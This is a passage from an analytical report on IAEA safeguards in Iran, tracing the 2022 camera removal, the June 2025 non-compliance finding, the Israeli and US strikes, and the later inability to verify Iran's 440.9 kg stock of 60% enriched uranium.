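The next loss began when the IAEA Board, meeting in Vienna on 8 June 2022, censured Iran by 30 votes to 2, with Russia and China against and 3 abstentions. Inspectors had found uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, and Grossi had told the Board that Iran's explanations were not technically credible. Davenport (2022), in *IAEA Board Rebukes Iran*, notes that Iran's retaliation did not affect the investigation that had prompted the censure. The undeclared sites dated from before 2004, while the cameras that Iran wanted removed monitored current activities.

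Iran told the agency of its decision the same day. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant, and stored them in Iran under seal. About 40 cameras required by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The 27 removed cameras had mostly covered work that did not involve uranium gas, such as making and testing centrifuge parts.

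According to GOV/INF/2022/14, which the IAEA issued on 9 June 2022, the removal of the cameras meant that the agency could no longer have full confidence that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, ore concentrate and heavy water it had produced since February 2021. The agency had already given up on recovering a full record of rotor and bellows production because of the lost Karaj data, but it had still expected to be able to check Iran's figures against the sealed recordings if the deal came back. It might still manage that comparison if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures."

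Grossi explained the three to four weeks to reporters by saying that his experts knew the workshops and their capacity, so they could project production across a short gap. If a workshop can make at most ten rotors a day, it could make up to 250 uncounted rotors in 25 days without cameras, enough for one cascade and part of a second. In five months, it could make up to 1,500, enough for more than eight cascades. The estimate also depends on Iran not having opened another workshop, which becomes harder to believe as the gap gets longer.

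Grossi also warned that missing the deadline would be "a fatal blow" to the nuclear deal. To restore the deal's limits, the parties needed a baseline, an agreed count of what Iran had at the start, to measure reductions against. Without one, he said, "it's anybody's guess." This was somewhat exaggerated, since he told a reporter who pressed him that inspectors could still review and compare Iran's declarations, though less accurately than the parties required. In November, the agency wrote that it could establish a new baseline in time.

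### Partial repairs and a permanent loss

By September 2022, more than twelve weeks had passed. The IAEA set out what it would take to recover the lost knowledge. Iran would have to hand over all its production records. Inspectors would have to establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate, and then test Iran's records through additional measures, including visits under the Additional Protocol. Even if all this worked, inspectors would have "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

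In November, the IAEA added that it could not rule out that Iran's activity since June had differed significantly from what it had previously observed at the declared locations. That undermined the reasoning behind the three to four weeks, because inspectors can estimate production during a gap in monitoring only if they know the maximum rate.

A new baseline would also have been less useful than the old record. Inspectors would have counted the centrifuges Iran chose to show them and kept watch from then on, but they could not have told from that count whether Iran had moved other machines elsewhere in the meantime.

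The IAEA reinstalled some equipment in 2023 under a joint statement it had issued with Iran in March. In May, it installed cameras at the Isfahan workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows (IAEA, 2023). Iran's spokesman said there were ten, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2023). The National (2023) reported that Grossi said Iran was allowing only a "fraction" of the monitoring equipment he expected. He had not said whether the agency could see the recordings, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran*.

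The agency also installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant, where Iran was making 60% uranium. These would alert inspectors to changes in enrichment much faster than sampling, which was how they had found the particles of up to 83.7% at Fordow a few months earlier. The monitors came under the safeguards agreement rather than the JCPOA (Institute for Science and International Security, 2023). They improved the monitoring of uranium in known plants, which was already fairly good, but could not help inspectors find an unknown plant.

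In its May 2025 report, GOV/2025/24, the IAEA still gave February 2021 as the date it had last verified centrifuge component manufacturing, despite the cameras in Isfahan. It concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that it would "not be possible to restore" that continuity.

### What stayed measured

The table shows what inspectors could and could not follow, with the latest verification dates as of that report.

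| Item | What inspectors could do after February 2021 | Last verified |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Verify cylinders once they left the process | 17 May 2025 |
| Other declared enriched uranium | Verify it outside the process; rely on Iran's estimates for the rest | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Visit regularly and count cascades, but no longer daily on request | 27–28 May 2025 |
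| Centrifuges in storage | Keep cameras running until June 2022, without seeing the recordings | February 2021 |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | The same; some cameras returned in 2023 | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Keep cameras running until June 2022, without seeing the recordings | February 2021 |
| Heavy water | Keep a flow meter running until June 2022; check satellite images for signs of operation | February 2021 |
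| Places Iran had not declared | Make no visits under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

Heavy water mattered least in these years. It is used in a type of reactor that can produce plutonium, another bomb material, but Iran's reactor of that type was still unfinished in May 2025.

The evidence on the 60% uranium improved over the period. In August 2021, the agency reported a stock of 10.0 kg and had verified about 8.7 kg of the production, while the rest was Iran's estimate. By 2025, it had verified all of the production. The figures also matched after the cameras came down. In August 2022, inspectors found 36.5 kg of 60% uranium in storage at the fuel plant in Isfahan. Another 16.5 kg arrived in September, and on 24 October they verified 53 kg, exactly the total of those two amounts.

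The IAEA published no comparable figure for centrifuges, but its reports indicate the scale of the problem. In February 2021, the main plant at Natanz had four complete cascades of centrifuges more advanced than the IR-1, and Fordow had none. By May 2025, the two plants had 75 such cascades. At about 174 machines each, Iran had added more than 12,000 centrifuges, mostly while nobody outside Iran could count how many it was making. Some were probably older machines from storage. If Iran had made one extra centrifuge for every 70 it installed, it would have had enough for another cascade.

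The danger from a hidden cascade would have depended on where its uranium came from. At the output Goldston estimates, one IR-6 cascade could turn 60% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about 50 days. But Iran would have had to take about 42 kg of 60% uranium, a tenth of what it held in May 2025, from a stock that inspectors visited and measured. Inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks. They could have reported that the uranium was missing but not where it had gone, so Israel would have known of a clear violation without knowing what to strike.

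Iran could have avoided that alarm by starting from uranium that inspectors had never seen. Under the JCPOA, inspectors made sure that all ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from uranium ore, went to the declared conversion plant in Isfahan. But since February 2021 they hadn't known how much Iran was producing or importing. Starting from natural uranium, one cascade would have needed almost six years to enrich enough for a bomb. Six cascades, with about a thousand centrifuges, or one for every twelve that Iran had installed, would have needed a year. They would also have required more than six tonnes of uranium and a secret plant to turn it into gas. This route was much slower and harder to hide, but inspectors had lost sight of both the centrifuges and the ore concentrate it required.

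### Two readings of the gap

On the pessimistic reading, nobody could rule out a hidden plant, so other governments had to plan for one. *Part 3* quotes Davenport's warning that removing the cameras would "fuel speculation that Iran is diverting materials for covert activities." The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) argued that the gap at Karaj, which it dated from June 2021 to January 2022, made it doubtful that the agency could establish whether Iran had diverted centrifuge parts. After the December 2021 compromise, The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* reported that experts were increasingly worried about a "sneakout," in which Iran would make progress towards a bomb where inspectors weren't looking.

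Iran's history supported this reading. Iran had begun the Fordow enrichment plant in secret. In May 2022, the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare past work on uranium metal, and Iran said it could not locate containers that had left another undeclared site in 2018.

One reason for reassurance is that inspectors still closely watched the declared stock of enriched uranium, which Iran would have needed for any quick bomb. In June 2022, the Arms Control Association noted that Iran had moved most of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% from the enrichment plants to Isfahan. Iran would have had to bring it back to enrich it further, which would have taken time and made detection more likely. The association took the move as a sign that Iran did not intend to make weapons-grade uranium immediately.

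That inference assumes that Natanz and Fordow were the only places where Iran could enrich uranium. If Iran had a secret plant, it could have sent the uranium there directly from Isfahan. In 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security raised this concern and called for more inspections, because it thought the storage site might be less thoroughly monitored than the enrichment plants. Iran began facilitating stricter safeguards at the site in February 2025.

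The monitoring gap justified planning for a secret plant, but it was not evidence that one existed. A government that feared the worst should have pushed for better monitoring of the Isfahan stock, since a hidden cascade was most dangerous if Iran could feed it with uranium already enriched to 60%. The pessimists were right, though, that inspectors could no longer put an upper limit on Iran's hidden enrichment capacity. Inspectors could report the stock of 60% uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but they could give centrifuge numbers only for the plants they knew about.

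Without the camera recordings, other governments could still check an Israeli claim about Iran's uranium stock against an IAEA report. But if Israel claimed that Iran was hiding a thousand centrifuges, they had to choose between Israeli intelligence and Iranian denials. Iran had put itself in this position. If it had left the cameras running and released the recordings, it could have used them to rebut a false accusation.

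## The non-compliance finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the next day Israel began bombing. The breach concerned uranium that Iran had never declared and had mostly processed before 2004, not its 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Israel justified its attack partly by making a claim about weapons work that the inspectors had not made.

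On 31 May 2025, the IAEA Secretariat told governments what it believed had happened at several sites in Iran. On 12 June, the governments on the agency's Board voted on whether this amounted to non-compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement.

### Four undeclared places

The Secretariat set out its conclusions in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25, 2025), issued on the same day as the stockpile figures. Inspectors had been questioning Iran since 2019 about four places where they suspected undeclared nuclear work, and in November 2024 the Board requested the report to get a single assessment of everything the agency knew.

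The most direct evidence of weapons research concerns Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. The IAEA concluded that technicians there drilled and processed natural uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources. This type of neutron source sits at the centre of an implosion bomb, where the shock wave from the surrounding explosives crushes it, releasing the neutrons that start the chain reaction. According to the agency, Iran built small test versions into scaled-down implosion systems and set off at least two of these systems, on 15 February and 3 July 2003.

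Iran carried out four tests that year with full-size hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan, an explosives range near Abadeh. It was also preparing to use neutron detectors in later tests, though the agency doesn't know whether those tests took place.

Varamin was a pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore into oxide between 1999 and 2003 and perhaps made small amounts of UF6. When Iran closed the plant, it removed equipment and uranium in containers, which the agency traced to Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran. Iran kept them there until 2018, when some containers probably left the yard intact. Inspectors don't know where those containers went.

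The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an undeclared "structured" nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that Turquzabad later stored what remained of it. Public statements soon blurred this distinction. In his speech to the Board on 9 June, Grossi included Turquzabad in the programme and left out Lavisan-Shian, while the Board's resolution included Turquzabad and left out Marivan. Turquzabad belongs on the agency's separate list of places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material.

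Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, identify the unnamed programme as the Amad Plan, Iran's crash effort to build nuclear weapons. They complain that the agency left out about 15 other major sites of the plan. They also find the word "structured" misleading because they believe Iran's weapons work continued after 2003, smaller and better hidden. If they are right, the agency's finding that it saw no sign of such a structured programme today is less reassuring.

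### Uranium missing from a laboratory

Scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000 without telling the IAEA. Iran declared the experiments in 2003. To account for the uranium, inspectors had to know how much had ended up in the waste. They could not measure this well, so they used Iran's figure. In 2014 they re-examined the waste with better instruments and found a discrepancy within the margin of error.

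Iran itself made a better measurement possible in March 2022. It took the metal and waste, which by its own declaration contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, to its conversion plant in Isfahan and dissolved them. Almost all the laboratory's uranium came from one foreign supplier and contained a known trace of uranium-236, an isotope that is practically absent from natural ore. In the tank at Isfahan the trace was weaker than it should have been, so uranium from elsewhere had got in. Inspectors could then work out how much had come from the laboratory:

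laboratory uranium = uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 share measured ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's material)

Suppose a tank holds 300 kg of uranium and the trace is 10% too weak. Then 270 kg came from the laboratory and 30 kg from somewhere else. If the operators declared 300 kg of laboratory uranium, 30 kg of it is missing, and an inspector who measured only the total would not have noticed.

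The agency did not give the actual shortfall but described it as far larger than measurement error could explain. Iran replied that the tank already contained an unknown amount of material from earlier use, which is common at the plant. That may well explain the extra uranium, but it doesn't explain why the laboratory's waste held less uranium than Iran had declared.

Iran also argued that nothing could be missing because the laboratory material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The agency concluded instead that Iran's declaration that year must already have been wrong, since nobody had removed anything afterwards. Iran had probably made more uranium metal than it admitted, and more than the roughly 10 kg that the agency had traced to Lavisan-Shian.

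This uranium metal matters because Iran used some of it in weapons experiments, and because inspectors can't call a country's declarations complete while they know uranium is missing from them. The quantities hardly matter as bomb fuel. Ten kilograms of natural uranium contain about 70 grams of uranium-235, and the full 302.7 kg would be a twentieth of the natural uranium needed for one bomb.

### Iran's reply

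Iran answered within days in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran's main complaint was that the assessments of the four places came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, which Iran called a staunch enemy that sabotages Iranian sites and assassinates Iranian scientists.

Iran had reason to question some of the evidence. The agency lists information from third parties among its sources, and its account of the 2003 tests appears to rely heavily on photographs and documents it did not produce. Inspectors located Marivan by comparing ground photographs with satellite images, including the outline of the mountains, and confirmed the match when they visited in 2020. The match shows where the photographs were taken, but not what Iran did there. At Lavisan-Shian, inspectors could not take useful samples because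 Iran had demolished the buildings and cleared the site before they arrived in June 2004.

The uranium particles are much stronger evidence, because inspectors collected them themselves at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Some of the particles from Turquzabad have the same uranium-236 and uranium-234 ratios as the laboratory's material. On 28 May, Iran told the agency that a network of Iranians and foreigners had planted the contamination at Varamin and Turquzabad. To do that, the saboteurs would have needed uranium with the same ratios as the laboratory's. Iran said it had not been told about the match before the report, while the agency said it had told Iran recently and that Iran might need more time to respond.

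When inspectors asked whether the security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded any saboteurs, Iran said it had installed the cameras only after the site received publicity on 27 September 2018. The agency replied that photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that such photographs existed. A dated photograph could settle the disagreement, but the agency did not print one in the report.

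Iran also argued that in December 2015 the Board had closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this argument unconvincing. The Board closed its inquiry into past weapons research, but Iran's duty to account for its nuclear material continued. Iran could have met that duty by showing where the uranium had gone, without admitting to a weapons programme.

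### The resolution of 12 June

The resolution, GOV/2025/38, has the same title as the IAEA's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. In paragraph 3, the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. The breach was therefore Iran's handling of the inspectors' questions. The Board mentioned the earlier nuclear work as background.

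In paragraph 4, the Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. In paragraph 5, it found that Grossi's inability to give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence. But in paragraph 6 it put off the formal report to the Council, promising only to deal with the "timing and content" later.

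The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a joint statement introducing the resolution, explains that the sponsors delayed a referral to give Iran a "final opportunity" to cooperate, after which the Board could declare the breach remedied. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that diplomats told Reuters a referral would need a second resolution, as it had in 2005 and 2006.

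Nineteen of the 35 governments on the board voted in favour, one more than a bare majority. *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (Jones, 2025), citing diplomatic sources, reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran called the resolution political. It had objected to the November 2024 resolution as the work of Western governments that had themselves failed to keep the 2015 deal, and noted that many members had not supported that resolution.

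A more practical objection was that the vote could wreck the ongoing talks between Tehran and Washington. The sponsors insisted that the vote would strengthen the talks, because any lasting agreement would require Iran to cooperate with inspectors. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had violated its obligations but opposed a resolution during the talks. It expected Iran to respond by expanding enrichment or restricting inspectors, which could lead to escalation and raise the risk of war.

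Recent events supported that concern. On 16 November 2024, inspectors verified that Iran had begun preparing to stop adding to its stock of 60% uranium, as its officials had discussed with Grossi two days earlier. After Western governments tabled a critical resolution, Iran reversed the preparations. If Iran had stopped adding to the stock, it would presumably have been much smaller than the 408.6 kg it reached in May 2025. Iran might have found another reason to resume, but in this case the censure led it to abandon a concrete limit on the material that most worried the Board.

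### What the Board left out

The Board found that inspectors could not rule out diversion, which is much weaker than finding that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon. Inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared uranium had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden. They had verified the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, so their doubts did not come from it.

The Board also did not make enrichment to 60% part of the breach, so the violations in paragraph 3 did not depend on the size of Iran's declared stock of 60% uranium. In the preamble, the Board noted Grossi's "serious concern" about how fast Iran was accumulating highly enriched uranium. But the Secretariat had acknowledged in its report that enrichment under safeguards is not forbidden in itself, and Iran made the same point in its reply.

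The Board also did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The Secretariat had reported "no credible indications" that Iran still had an undeclared, structured programme like the earlier one, though it was concerned by former senior officials' repeated claims that Iran had everything it needed to make a weapon. In their statement, the sponsors mentioned the former officials but left out the "no credible indications" finding. Grossi did not repeat it in his speech on 9 June, and it isn't in the resolution. Governments on the Board had the full report, but anyone who followed the debate only through the speeches and the resolution would have missed this reassuring finding.

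### Nine bombs and a claim from intelligence

Iran responded to the vote the same day by announcing that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade centrifuges at Fordow. The new site made the old dispute over modified Code 3.1 more urgent, because Iran had gone back to the earlier rule, under which a state normally need not submit design information until 180 days before nuclear material first arrives. The site was also a further concern for inspectors, who had been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021.

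Israel attacked on 13 June. In his address announcing the operation, Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran had produced enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs (Netanyahu, 2025, *Operation Rising Lion*). Anyone could check this against the stock reported by the IAEA, which was enough for nine bombs at 42 kg each, with some left over.

Netanyahu then claimed that Iran had in recent months taken unprecedented "steps to weaponize this enriched uranium". He did not say what the steps were, where they had taken place or what his source was, so the claim presumably came from Israeli intelligence. Because it came directly after his statement about the nine bombs, listeners could easily find it just as credible.

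By the IAEA's account, Iran had already made neutron sources and tested full-size implosion systems in 2003. If Netanyahu's "never taken before" referred to weapons work as a whole, he was claiming that Iran had gone beyond those experiments. He may have meant something narrower, such as preparing to turn enriched uranium gas into bomb parts, since the metal in the 2003 experiments was natural uranium. Outsiders could not tell which he meant or whether he was right.

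His timetable was less controversial. He thought Iran could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps a few months, which was in the range that independent analysts gave at the time. But those analysts could not confirm that Iran had started to produce one.

Grossi gave several interviews the following week. He told CNN that the agency had found no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon", according to DefenseMirror's *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He described the time Iran would have needed as "not for tomorrow, maybe not a matter of years", according to *No proof Iran is working on a nuclear bomb*, a news report archived by News Sniffer.

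Grossi told Sky News only that the agency could not say there was a systematic effort to build a weapon, but some coverage overstated this. LaPresse's report on the interview, *We do not believe Tehran was trying to develop a nuclear weapon* (2025), says the agency believed Iran was not trying to build one. The difference matters because inspectors mainly follow nuclear material. They had not been able to visit undeclared places under the Additional Protocol since 2021, and might never have noticed a team designing detonators in an ordinary workshop. The lack of evidence for a systematic effort also does not rule out scattered research, which Albright and colleagues believe continued after 2003.

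American intelligence agencies, which don't rely on Iran for access, had also assessed by the end of May that Iran had not begun a weapons programme. The Arms Control Association noted that this supported the IAEA's assessment. Israel may have had newer information or interpreted the same information differently, and the United States did join the war. But on the public evidence of June 2025, Iran had enough uranium for several bombs and had not clearly decided to make one, and Netanyahu's nine-bomb figure didn't show whether it had.

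### Whether the finding led to the attack

The attack came one day after the vote, which is the main reason to suspect a connection. According to Netanyahu, the first strikes hit the Natanz enrichment plant, leading nuclear scientists and Iran's ballistic missile programme. Israel could not have found, assigned and rehearsed all those targets in a day. It must have prepared the operation well before the Board met, which is a reason to doubt that the vote caused the attack.

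Washington was also preparing for trouble before the vote, so at least some of the alarm did not depend on how the IAEA board would vote. On 11 June, the State Department announced that it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the Middle East, and there were reports of people leaving Kuwait and Bahrain over security concerns. This doesn't prove that Israel had already chosen a date or told the Americans. The State Department had reason to be cautious anyway, because President Trump had publicly warned of Israeli or American air strikes if the nuclear talks failed, and Iran had threatened American bases in return.

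Netanyahu's address supports the same conclusion. He mentioned neither the IAEA nor the resolution, although a day-old finding of non-compliance would have been an obvious argument to use on an international audience. He explained the timing by Iran's conduct in the talks with Washington, saying that it was playing for time and refused to give up enrichment. In 2012, he had told the UN that his case rested on IAEA reports anyone could read. In 2025, he used a number that could be derived from those reports without citing them, and he based the urgency of his case on evidence that was not public.

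It is harder to rule out that the vote affected the timing. Albright and colleagues wrote on 6 June that the United States and its European partners would reportedly seek a resolution at the meeting starting on 9 June, so an Israeli government that was ready to attack could have expected one and waited a few days for it. Governments that had just declared Iran in breach would find it more awkward to treat Iran purely as a victim, and some of them might not have voted for the resolution during an attack. Waiting would therefore have been sensible, but nothing in the address or the resolution shows that Israel timed the attack this way.

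Israel used the agency's work to build its case before the attack. When the report appeared, the Israeli government took it as proof that Iran's programme was not peaceful, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*. After the vote, Israel called on the world to respond "decisively". The finding probably made the attack easier to defend abroad. If the Board had rejected the resolution, Israel would have lost a useful argument but kept its plans, its intelligence claim and its demand that Iran stop enriching.

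### Iran's charge against the agency

Iranian officials blamed Grossi personally. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had accused him of procrastination that "paved the way" for Israel. The foreign ministry's spokesman accused Grossi in the Saudi newspaper Okaz of hiding the truth in a report that Israel then used as a pretext, and of making the agency a partner in the aggression.

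Iran's ambassador to the UN put a more detailed case to the Security Council on 20 June, in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 20 juin 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025). He accused Grossi of complicity by omission, arguing that Grossi had known of Israel's threats against inspected facilities and done nothing to deter them. When reporters asked about those threats on 9 June, Grossi had spoken of Israel's concerns and had not cited two resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference against attacks on peaceful nuclear sites. Grossi had also not condemned Israel after the bombing started.

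Grossi told CNN that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action" and that any such action was a political decision unrelated to what the agency was saying, according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*. On 9 June, four days before the attack, he had told the Board that a diplomatic solution with strong IAEA verification was the only way forward.

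The charge that Grossi hid the truth is weak, because the "no credible indications" sentence was in the report from the start and the Arms Control Association quoted it before the vote. The agency can't control how governments use its findings, but Grossi could have repeated the sentence to the Board on 9 June, when it might have influenced how governments and reporters understood the case. He emphasised it much more after the strikes. His defence that military decisions have nothing to do with the agency's reports is also a little too simple, because Israeli leaders had been citing those reports in their threats since 2012.

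Iran complained that Grossi failed to prevent the attack, but he had no means of stopping it. He could have condemned the threats, and perhaps should have. Withholding the report would have been worse than issuing it, since the Board had requested it and Iran could have kept avoiding questions it had left unanswered for six years.

The finding gave Israel no legal authority to attack. The IAEA's Statute provides for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council, a step the Board had just postponed. Under the UN Charter, states may use force with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how far self-defence covers an attack that hasn't happened yet. Netanyahu's case depended on self-defence. He spoke of stopping a danger before it had "fully materialized", and he estimated that the first Iranian bomb could be a year away.

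In paragraph 11 of the resolution, the Board expressed support for diplomacy, including the American talks with Iran. The resolution's sponsors, including the United States, had assured governments that it was "not an act of escalation". Nine days after the vote, the United States sent its own bombers against Iran's underground nuclear sites, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* reported. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors, and there was now a dispute over whether they could return to seek the answers Iran had been given a "final opportunity" to provide.

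## Threats after the measurements stopped

Inspectors last checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% shortly before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it that day, and this was still the latest figure in late 2026. The agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021 and 2022. After the attack it also lost track of the uranium, the only quantity outsiders could have compared with an Israeli red line.

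### Why the figure is still 440.9 kg

The estimate is good for the day it describes. The IAEA said in September 2025 that it had combined Iran's own information, inspectors' checks up to 12 June, and assumptions based on how the plants had been running. By this count, the stock had grown by 32.3 kg in 27 days, close to the rate of the previous months. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) adds in a footnote that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the other 8 kg is less than a fifth of the amount needed for a bomb.

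The agency can't say how much of this uranium is left or where it is. Bombs may have destroyed or buried some of it, and Iran may have moved some. On the day of the attack, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded site.

The stock could also have grown. Iran had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. If it still had working centrifuges and got the same yield as at Fordow that spring, it could have turned this into about 55 kg at 60%, more than enough for another bomb.

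The agency keeps repeating its estimate for 13 June 2025 because it has nothing newer. Its 2026 reports give that date, but readers of the news can easily miss it. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times wrote that Iran "maintains" 972 pounds (440.9 kg) of 60% enriched uranium, though the same article quoted the agency as unable to give the current size of the stock. In November, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* listed 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, which add up to exactly the 9,040.5 kg of enriched UF6 that the agency estimated Iran had on 13 June 2025.

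The agency's wording became steadily more serious while the number stayed the same. The quotations below come from its reports, with those for the two November reports taken from Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* and The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

| Date of report | Time since the attack | What the agency wrote |
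|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | Under 3 months | It cannot quantify the stock "with the same confidence and accuracy as before" |
| 12 November 2025 | 5 months | Verification is "long overdue" |
| 27 February 2026 | 8 months | It has no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts" |
| 4 June 2026 | Almost 12 months | The lack of access is "a matter of proliferation concern" |
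| 13 November 2026 | 17 months | It "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" |

The agency's goal is to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month.

The Board's similar finding in June 2025 arose from undeclared uranium. By November 2026, the doubt extended to declared uranium that inspectors had once verified. This is still not a finding that Iran has diverted anything, as Tabnak pointed out when it published the text.

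Inspectors could weigh the uranium again if Iran let them in, but the result might be hard to interpret. If they found only 390 of the 441 kg, the missing 51 kg, more than a bomb's worth, could be under rubble, have leaked from burst cylinders, or be in a secret plant. Before the attack, Iran would have found it very hard to explain such a shortfall innocently.

### From a safety stop to a shutout

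The bombing ended the inspections before Tehran made any decision to end them. The agency stopped its work on 13 June 2025 for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* says that Iran asked the inspectors to leave, but the agency describes their withdrawal at the end of June as its own decision. An Iranian law that followed on 2 July bars cooperation with the agency until the country's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met. According to Iran International, Grossi told the Board in September that the law "may create obligations domestically" but not for the IAEA.

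For some months, Iran let inspectors back into facilities that had not been bombed. The IAEA counted 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the June attacks. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. According to the IAEA, they had visited seven of the 13 by November and all but one by the end of February 2026. The remaining one was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material.

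Inspectors did not enter any of the bombed sites, which were the ones that mattered for the stockpile figure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025) explained that Iran also owed the agency a special report on the location and condition of the uranium there. Iran agreed to provide this report in the Cairo agreement of 9 September 2025, which set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites. The agency was still waiting for it in November 2026.

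The Cairo agreement soon ran into the dispute over UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal, which would bring back the old sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use a veto to block their return. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that a draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

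The restored resolutions also require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which lowered the legal limit from the 2015 deal's 3.67% to zero. Zero is a simple threshold, but no inspector could then enter an enrichment plant to check it. Iran, Russia and China don't accept that the old resolutions are back in force.

In a resolution on 20 November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report before each of its quarterly meetings on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium, as well as on its centrifuges. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The resolution was probably not the only reason, because Ynetnews had reported eight days earlier that Iran considered the agreement void. The Board was asking for the measurements that earlier threats had relied on, but the Secretariat could offer only its estimate for 13 June.

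The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its inspections. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and to the heavy water plant at Khondab. The agency's next report, in June, contained no major changes to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The stated aim of the war was to keep Iran from building a bomb, but after three months of war nobody could tell from the agency's figures whether Iran was any further from one.

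On 10 June, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to verify it. A better chance to restore the measurements came a week later, when Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to Tabnak's text of the November report, the two sides would decide what to do with the enriched uranium in a final agreement, and one option was to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.

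Diluting 440.9 kg of uranium from 60% to 5% enrichment would take about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors would have had to measure the highly enriched uranium before it was diluted, so the world would have learned how much was left. On 24 June, Grossi expected inspectors to reach the enrichment sites eventually under the memorandum (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). But Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, three weeks after signing it. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said on 19 July that the United States had stopped meeting all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. Inspectors then could not enter even the Tehran research reactor, which they had visited the previous autumn.

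In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council over the older breach, which Al-Monitor (2026) distinguished from the standoff over the bombed sites. The referral has not brought the inspectors back. According to the Arms Control Association, Pezeshkian told Fox News on 24 September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

### An enrichment plant without an address

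On 12 June 2025, hours after the Board found Iran in breach, Iran told the agency in writing that it "intends to establish" a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The design documents were ready for inspectors to examine at the site. The agency arranged a visit for 13 June but cancelled it when Israel attacked.

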